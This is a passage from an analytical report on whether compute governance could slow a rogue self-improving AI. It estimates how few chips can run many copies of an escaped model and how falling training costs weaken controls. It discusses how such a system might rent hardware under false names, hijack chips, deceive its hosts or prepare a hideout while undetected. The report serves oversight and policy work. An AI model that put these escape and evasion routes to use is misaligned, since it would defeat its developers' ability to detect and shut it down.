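# Limiting compute to slow a rogue self-improving AI

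## What compute is and why a rogue AI would need it

"Compute" means the computing power used for AI, and compute governance is the practice of tracking, restricting or shutting off the chips that provide it. The United States has practiced one form of compute governance since October 2022, when it broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Export rules target governments and companies, but tracking, restricting or shutting off chips might also work against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' intent and outside their control. Such a system is software, which is easy to copy and hard to recall. But it needs hardware to run on, and the obvious ways of making itself more capable need a lot of hardware. How far limits on hardware would slow a rogue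 AI depends on how much hardware it needs, where it could get that hardware, and who could take it away.

### Chips, operations and weights

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" can mean either a total amount of work, counted in FLOP, or the capacity of hardware, counted in operations per second.

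Training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates. One H100 chip performs at most about 2×10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalog of data centers. At that speed, a single chip would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. Real clusters don't reach peak speed, so they would take longer.

Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This theoretical figure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running a model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its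 capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A rogue AI would use much of its hardware to run agents, so counts in H100-equivalents probably understate how useful the newest chips would be to it.

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek, for example, releases open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

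Compute goes to three kinds of work:

- Training compute produces the weights, as in Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP.
- Inference compute runs a model that already exists, for instance each time ChatGPT answers a question.
- Experiment compute tests research ideas before a main training run, for instance by training a small model ten times over to see whether a new method helps.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training one took tens of thousands. Developing a model also takes compute for experiments. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final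 training runs. The size of a final training run therefore understates the compute needed to develop a model. A rogue AI working on a better successor would also need compute for experiments, except where it could reuse methods that others had already worked out.

### The steps to self-improvement

A rogue AI would have to complete six steps to copy and improve itself, and the proposed controls act at different steps. Know-your-customer rules require cloud providers to verify who rents their machines. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Workload classification uses outside signals, such as power use, to infer what kind of job a computer is running. A compute cap is a legal or technical limit on how much compute one actor or job may use.

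| Step | What it takes | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its weights | Storage out of the developer's reach, but no AI chips | Security inside the developer's data centers |
| Find hardware | Chips to rent, buy or hijack | Know-your-customer rules, chip tracking, location verification |
| Run copies | Inference compute for as long as the copies work | Workload classification, caps on inference, shutdown by the chips' owner |
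| Do research | Experiment compute | Workload classification, compute caps |
| Train or modify a successor | Training compute, often on many linked chips | Caps on training and cluster size, limits built into chips |
| Expand | More chips, electricity and money | All of the above, plus limits on making and exporting chips |

Storing an AI's weights takes only disk space, so controls on chips cannot eliminate a rogue AI whose weights have leaked. They can keep it from running, but only until a person or another copy of the AI finds hardware to run it on. Limits on compute can therefore delay a rogue AI, and how useful the delay is depends on what people do during it.

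A system that can run copies of itself could do harm without ever improving, since it could work, earn money or break into computers. A cap sized to catch large training runs would not affect it. After the research step, a system could either modify itself or train a successor from scratch, and the two routes leave very different traces. Sastry and colleagues note that fine-tuning and similar enhancements typically take far less compute than the initial training, so a system that modifies itself needs much less than one that trains a successor.

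### Inside, outside or sheltered

Which controls apply depends heavily on where the system is running.

A rogue AI may still be inside its developer's data center, where it can use some of the best hardware in the world without paying for electricity. Know-your-customer rules don't help in this case, because the customer is the developer, which has a legitimate account and a legitimate reason to run enormous jobs. The main obstacles for the AI are the developer's own security and the developer's ability to switch the machines off if it notices anything wrong.

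The AI may instead have copied itself onto outside hardware that it rents under a false name, buys through intermediaries or hijacks. Most of the controls in the table fit this situation best, because the AI has to keep acquiring machines from people who would cut it off if they knew what it was.

Finally, a company or a state may shelter the system, perhaps for profit or military advantage, or because the system has deceived the people in charge. The owner of the chips is then protecting the system, so only outsiders can apply pressure, for example by withholding new chips or threatening the owner.

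A system could move from one of these situations to another, and it would have good reason to. While undetected inside a developer's data center, it could prepare a safe place to run elsewhere.

### Why compute looked governable

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and industry. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the argument, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The argument starts by contrasting chips, which are physical objects and in some respects like uranium, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are intangible and cost almost nothing to copy. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because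 only a few firms can make it.

Compute is detectable because frontier AI takes so much of it in one place. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and sites have grown since. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest that Epoch AI lists, draws 1,246 megawatts and holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Satellites can spot buildings that large, but Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models run inside it. Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI searches satellite images, permits and company statements for AI data centers, and by December 3, 2026 its catalog covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the catalog mostly skips sites that opened before 2024, but Epoch AI also warns that it can miss sites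 below 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, thousands of times the few dozen chips that Sastry and colleagues allowed for one copy of a model.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users also can't use the same computing power at the same time, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm. Excludability matters most against a rogue AI, but how much it helps differs across the three situations. A developer can exclude a system from its own data center, but only once it knows it needs to. A company or state that shelters the system doesn't want to exclude it. When access is stolen, Sastry and colleagues write that hackers "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected." That is plausible for one intruder on one machine,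 but less reassuring for software that has copies running elsewhere. It also depends on detecting the intrusion, which is the hard part.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speeds, no matter who is using the chips. A count of the chips within a rogue AI's reach would give an upper limit on how many copies it could run, although it wouldn't show whether any were running.

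The AI chip supply chain is about as narrow as it was in 2024. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Three companies make most of the specialized memory. The main exception is Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Pressure on these firms affects only chips not yet made, so it would do little against a system that needs a few thousand chips next month, because millions are already in service. It could do much more over a couple of years, because sales grow so fast that recent shipments make up most of the stock.

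Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly about human developers. Their proposals include reports from cloud providers, a registry of chips and shared control over risky training runs, which work best on organizations that regulators can find and penalize. They discuss rogue systems only briefly, mentioning that future models might pursue unintended goals and spread like a computer worm, and that a model in use inside an AI company might gain access to its own weights. They conclude from this that regulators should step in while a model is still in development and needs enough compute to be noticed, because copies of a finished model run on so little hardware that regulators will struggle to find them all.

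On that reasoning, control over compute is strongest before a dangerous model exists and weakest once its weights have escaped. It could matter again if the escaped system has to train a successor on a large scale to improve itself, because that takes compute that is scarce and visible. If the system can improve without such training, most of the 2024 argument doesn't apply. Heim and colleagues add that the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, but they think this matters less as long as the best models still take huge resources. That reassurance applies to a rogue AI only if it must match the best models to be dangerous.

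### How much compute exists, and who has it

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of this. Epoch AI's later estimates, from September 2026, put OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at about 1 million and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) at about 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute then running if chips take three months to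 install and about half if they take six. Epoch AI thinks likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos and posts.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is also concentrated by country. Based on customs records, Epoch AI puts about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. In principle, a handful of American companies could therefore switch off most of the hardware that a rogue AI might use.

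The remainder is still large in absolute terms. One percent of the compute running at the end of 2025 is 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet of 103,000 two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that pace continued, the cumulative total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

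Growth on this scale makes it easier to lose track of any fixed number of chips. A rogue AI that couldn't add chips would also fall behind legitimate developers, at least in hardware. OpenAI, for example, roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute. It illustrates this with a combined share of 20%, which would double in two and a half years if the two companies kept growing a third faster than the world total. An AI that escaped would then have a smaller fraction of the world's chips to find, but a rogue AI still inside its developer's data center would have more within reach.

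## How much hardware it takes to run copies of a frontier model

Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that one copy of a large model would need a few dozen chips, which is still roughly right for H100s. Chips that hold one set of weights can run hundreds of separate sessions at once, each with its own task and history. If each session counts as a copy, the next few hundred copies after the first need very little extra hardware. The number of sessions depends on the chips' memory capacity, computing speed and memory bandwidth.

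### Fitting the model into memory

For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights (also called parameters) must fit in the chips' own high-speed memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take 13 chips. At 4 bits, the same model needs 0.5 terabytes, which fits in a standard server of eight H100s with 640 gigabytes in total. Using fewer bits per weight, called quantization, usually reduces accuracy slightly.

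Real models are somewhat bigger than this arithmetic suggests. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, and its 4-bit version takes up about 595 gigabytes (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*). Part of the excess comes from scaling factors that 4-bit formats store alongside the weights. The model would still fit on eight H100s, with 45 gigabytes to spare.

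Its successor Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but the file Moonshot AI released in July 2026 is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Holding it takes the memory of 20 H100s, which in practice means three servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which is slightly too little, while one with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account of running the model by the hosting company Umans. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, but the cloud company Spheron ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, on a single B300 server.

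Eight chips can thus run a model close to the best of mid-2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists K3's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, as 88.3, compared with 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so a stolen copy of either model might need more or less hardware than K3.

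K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like most of the largest open models. Much of the network in these models is divided into blocks called experts, and a small part called the router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the amount of arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token.

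A computer without enough memory to hold all the weights can still run the model by keeping them on a disk and reading the active ones as needed, but this is slow. K3's active weights come to about 52 gigabytes, so a drive that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would take about five seconds to read them for each token. At that rate the model would produce fewer than 17,000 tokens a day.

Each copy also needs memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the context. How fast it grows depends heavily on the model's design. In one common layout, a model with 61 layers needs about 250 kilobytes per token, or 250 gigabytes for a context of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes a design that needs about 2% of that,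 or roughly 5 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter leaves 140 gigabytes free on a server of eight H100s. That is enough memory for about 28 copies with million-token contexts under DeepSeek's design, but not for even one under the common layout.

### Arithmetic, bandwidth and batching

Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For K3 that comes to 208 billion FLOP, so an H100 at its peak speed could do the arithmetic for nearly 10,000 tokens per second. Chips seldom get near that rate when they generate text, because they have to read the weights from memory before multiplying by them. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second.

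Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the two limits into one formula. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so each step lasts as long as the slower of them:

- Reading time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
- Arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second

The batch size is the number of requests the hardware processes together, and each request gets one token per step. Erdil's version applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Solmaz (2026) counts the total parameters in the reading time and adds the context memory of every request in the batch. Counting all the parameters overstates the reading for a single request, which needs only the experts chosen for its token. But different tokens need different experts, and if K3's router picked experts at random, a batch of 100 tokens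 would use about 84% of them.

Eight H100s running a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 32 billion active parameters like Kimi-K2.5, would take about 19 milliseconds to read all the weights, which allows at most 54 steps per second. The arithmetic for one request takes about 0.004 milliseconds. With only one request, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and in that time they could do the arithmetic for more than 4,000 others. One server can run so many copies because it can read the weights once and use them for every request in the batch.

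In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn considers a smaller model, with 69 billion parameters, that uses all its weights for each token and runs on hardware with the bandwidth of two H100s. With 64 users, the hardware reads 69.3 gigabytes of weights and 16.1 gigabytes of context at each step. This takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each user gets about 78 tokens per second. A single user would get about 96, so adding 63 users reduces the speed for each user by less than a fifth. In the benchmarks Finn cites, real systems reach 20% to 50% of the throughput that this kind of calculation predicts.

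Adding chips speeds up a single copy only up to a point. The chips split the memory reads and arithmetic, but they must exchange results several times per layer, and the delays add up as the group grows. By Erdil's formulas, a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits runs fastest on about 26 H100s, at about 240 tokens per second, and adding more chips would slow it down. Better hardware and software have since raised these maximum speeds, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* covers speeds of up to 423 tokens per second per user. Still, a rogue AI that acquired thousands of chips would mostly gain more copies of itself rather than faster ones.

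### What real servers manage

Lee and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.5 on eight B200s with 500 concurrent requests. With an efficient 4-bit format, the server generated 7,619 tokens per second, or about 15 per second for each request. With another 4-bit format and its accompanying software, the same server generated only 2,108 tokens per second. A rogue AI that was good at this kind of engineering could therefore get several times as much work out of a server as one that used the first setup it found.

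But those requests were only 512 tokens each, including the answer. An agent that works for hours on a codebase may carry hundreds of thousands of tokens of context. The cloud company Lambda tested Kimi K3 with requests of about 10,000 tokens on two servers with eight B200s each. The servers handled 32 requests at a time, and each request got about 10 tokens per second. That was a tutorial setup for a larger model, so the result is closer to the minimum this hardware can do than to the maximum.

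A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is a better guide to long-running work. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many a system can run at once, per megawatt of power, without falling below set speeds. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Nvidia's H200 chip supported 2,594 agents per megawatt and its newer GB300 system supported 61,354. If an H200 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, like the H100s in Sastry and colleagues' example, each chip supports about three agents. A GB300 chip, at an assumed 2 kilowatts, would support about 120.

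The age of the chips therefore matters a lot, and more than the difference in rated speed, since a GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis finds an even wider gap on Kimi K3, with a GB300 delivering 169 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user must get 107 tokens per second. The gap would probably be narrower for a system that could run slowly, but a rogue AI with only older chips would still run far fewer copies of the largest models than one with new chips.

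Much of the GB300's advantage comes from fast links between its 72 chips. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 under 192 combinations of network and software settings, and communication took up 89% of the running time on average. Twenty H100s in one building could run K3. If each were in a different place, they would have the same total memory but take much longer to exchange data.

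### From copies to workers

The number of copies doesn't measure how much work they do. Two groups have tried to express a large AI company's capacity as a number of human workers, by dividing the tokens it can process in a day by the tokens that match one person's working day.

Epoch AI made the better documented estimate in October 2025, for OpenAI running GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents available for inference, or 44% of the company's estimated total. Allowing for chips that run well below their peak, it calculated that this hardware could perform about 10^25 FLOP per day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI estimated actual use from the number of ChatGPT messages and got about 20 trillion tokens a day. The median of its combined estimate was 19 trillion.

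The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. First, people think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. Second, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks from the evaluation group METR that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the company's compute by the presumed computing power of a human brain, as older estimates did, would give only about 100,000.

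A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assumed that OpenAI could process 10^13 tokens per day and that a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in attempts of up to eight hours at a set of AI research problems. This gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Because the two estimates share a method, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The calculation also assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models.

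Only Epoch AI gives its estimate for a specific stock of chips. Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 per chip, and the ends of the interval give roughly 1 and 600. One worker equals about 2.7 million tokens per day, or 31 per second, which is roughly one copy writing continuously at an ordinary speed. At that rate, the 7,619 tokens per second that Lee and colleagues measured would be about 30 workers per B200. A B200 counts as more than two H100s, so this is close to Epoch AI's 15 per H100-equivalent.

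| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Digital workers, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 8 to 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 to 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 100,000 to 60 million |

The bottom row is less than 1% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. The middle row is already more than the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI counts at all the leading AI developers. The top row is the least certain, because it assumes a model that fits on eight chips and a small operator as efficient as OpenAI. Eight H100s would cost only $384 a day at the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumed in 2025.

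Taking away half of a rogue AI's chips limits it much more if it has few to begin with. An AI running Kimi K3 on two B200 servers can barely run at all after losing one, while an AI that loses half of its 100,000 chips still has about 750,000 workers.

### What "worker" leaves out

Epoch AI's figure covers only the tasks that AI can already do. GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because running more copies doesn't add skills that the model lacks. The range of tasks AI can do has widened a lot since October 2025, so the word "worker" describes newer models more accurately than it described GPT-5.

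A thousand workers also don't finish a project a thousand times faster than one. Some steps have to wait for others, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. The table also assumes that all the chips are running workers, which leaves none for experiments.

The number of tokens per task is the least certain figure, and it could be higher or lower for newer models. Longer and harder tasks require more planning and checking, and they involve more failed attempts. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and all its published scores come from its highest effort setting. But a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and it may not need its full context window. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when its software condensed the context at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full million.

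Compressing a model to fit on less hardware can also make it waste computation. Lee and colleagues asked two compressed versions of Kimi-K2.5 for the remainder when 54 is divided by 6. One answered correctly in 281 characters. The other, compressed by a cruder method, found the answer early but kept repeating itself for 260,000 characters, until it reached the length limit. A rogue AI with this problem would fit on fewer chips but get much less done on each one.

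## How fast the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks

A finished model such as Kimi K3, with its 1.56-terabyte file, will need just as much memory next year, but people keep finding ways to get the same capability from less hardware. They store weights with fewer bits (quantization), train small models to imitate large ones (distillation), improve the methods for training models from scratch, and build better chips. Published trend figures often combine these changes, although each would help a rogue AI in a different way.

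| Change | What it reduces | What a rogue AI would need to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Memory, and the time spent reading it | Its own weights and a little computing |
| Distillation | Memory and arithmetic per token | Enough compute to train a smaller model |
| Better training methods | Operations needed to train a new model | The methods, the data and the training compute |
| Better chips | Money and power per operation | Access to new chips |

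### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale. A typical method takes a small group of weights, say 32, and finds the largest. If that is 0.15, a 4-bit format can represent 15 evenly spaced values from −0.15 to 0.15, about 0.021 apart. The file then stores a 4-bit code for each weight and one scaling factor for the group. A weight of 0.07 becomes 0.064. With 3 bits there would be seven values, and the weight would become 0.05. With 2 bits there would be three, and it would become zero.

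Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for weights by nearly three quarters. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per weight for 4-bit models and calculates that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can run a model of about 40 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, the card could hold only about 11 billion parameters at 16 bits. Quantizing a finished model also speeds up text generation when memory bandwidth is the limit, but it does not reduce the resources needed to train it.

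Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually lowers its quality only slightly, but the loss grows quickly below that. Epoch AI left more extreme formats out of its estimate because they tend to lower output quality a lot. Moonshot AI already distributes K3 at about 4 bits per weight, so even a perfect 1-bit version would be only four times smaller. Quantization is close to a one-time reduction in size, so it can't explain a trend that continues year after year.

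### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many prompts. The developer saves the answers, often with the teacher's reasoning, and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which provides more information than the chosen token alone.

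The student needs less memory and less arithmetic per token, roughly in proportion to its size. A good teacher can also raise a model's scores without increasing the hardware it needs. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later DeepSeek released a version trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. That version scored 62% and ran on the same hardware. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

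A smaller student can lose much of the benefit of distillation. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a 14-billion-parameter model, which matched the larger student's 74% on MMLU-Pro but reached only 48% on GPQA-Diamond. Small students get better as methods improve. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled a newer R1 into a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond.

A rogue AI that held its own weights could act as the teacher for a student model, but it would still need enough chips to run itself for a long time and to train the student. The student would be a new model and might not share the original's goals.

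### Better training methods and better chips

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to produce a model from scratch. DeepSeek's V3, for example, outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with about a tenth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). DeepSeek achieved this partly by changing how the model stores context and selects experts, and by training it to predict several tokens at once.

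Better chips make each operation cheaper but don't change the number of operations needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. Costs fall fastest when chips and methods improve together. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

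### How far cheap hardware trails the frontier

Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, using releases up to August 2025. The single-card models trailed by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. They trailed by 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The newest card in the comparison cost less than $2,500.

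The lag was probably similar in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes about 19 gigabytes, so it would fit on an RTX 5090. Its score falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), so it was 10 to 12 months behind the frontier.

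The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that fit on a gaming card. From January to May 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many, such as the Kimi models, need a server.

If these lags hold, an escaped frontier model would stay ahead of publicly downloadable models for about four months. After 6 to 12 months, a different model with similar scores would run on hardware that a registry of data center chips would not cover.

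But Epoch AI points out that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that explanation. Epoch AI also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can fill 20,000 tokens with a single answer. A context of that length would take up about 15 gigabytes, reducing the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. A rogue AI working for days on one project would need even more context.

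### What falling prices measure

Prices for running AI have fallen even faster than these lags suggest. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Epoch AI's estimates that the price per token fell by a factor of 9, 40 or 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

Those figures are weak evidence of how fast hardware needs shrink, because prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or when chips get cheaper, and a cheaper model may use more tokens for the same task. MIRI cites another analysis that counts the tokens each task takes and finds prices falling only 5- to 10-fold a year. Limiting that analysis to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves a decline of about threefold a year. Threefold is a better guide than 900-fold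 to how many more copies a rogue AI could run on a fixed set of chips.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The classic estimate for training efficiency is also an improvement of about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The data cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

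*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They used several generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when a developer adds compute without changing methods, then credited any further improvement over time to better methods. MIRI points out that the estimate depends heavily on just 12 Llama models. Ho and colleagues also directly compared how much compute successive models used to reach the same score, and found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

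MIRI prefers the direct approach, which traces the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. It finds that this minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Its overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Part of the difference between this estimate and that of Ho and colleagues comes from distillation, which MIRI counts and Ho and colleagues exclude from their main estimate. Excluding distillation makes sense for measuring how fast research advances, but MIRI's approach is closer to the right measure for a rogue AI that can learn from an existing strong model.

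At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a rogue AI would have to obtain or generate that data as well as know the latest methods.

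### The decay formula

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

- Compute needed = starting compute ÷ *g*^*t*
- Years to reach a target = log(starting compute ÷ target compute) ÷ log(*g*)

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for a given capability would have to shrink 100-fold to reach 10^24 FLOP.

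| Yearly gain | Source | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.5 |

At peak speed, 190 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $280,000. Real training runs are slower than peak, so two or three times that is more realistic, excluding the experiments before the final run. This would be a small expense for a company, and a rogue AI with a modest income could afford it.

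Some models in Epoch AI's data matched earlier ones with even less training compute than a three- or sixfold annual reduction would predict. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an estimated 3.3×10^25 FLOP. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 got the same score with 4×10^24, about an eighth as much. Kimi K2.5 outscored Grok 4 within seven months, using about 1/86 of the compute.

Such pairs exaggerate the trend, because part of the difference comes from compute the earlier developer wasted. Progress looks less dramatic when compute is held roughly constant. Among models trained with 4 to 5×10^24 FLOP, the index rose from 142.2 in May 2025 to 145.8 in July, but only to 146.5 by December. Progress at a fixed scale seems to come in jumps, so the formula's smooth curve could be off by a year or more in any particular case.

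Some of the compute saved in training is offset by extra compute when the model runs. MIRI compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, a better model that took about a tenth of the training compute and came out about seven months later. The newer model reasons at length before answering and uses so many more tokens that it cost more to run. A rogue AI with few chips would find it easier to train such a model but harder to run many copies.

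### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements save a lot of compute in large training runs and almost none in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. At small scale, all the improvements together raised efficiency less than 100-fold, even with published estimates for changes they hadn't tested.

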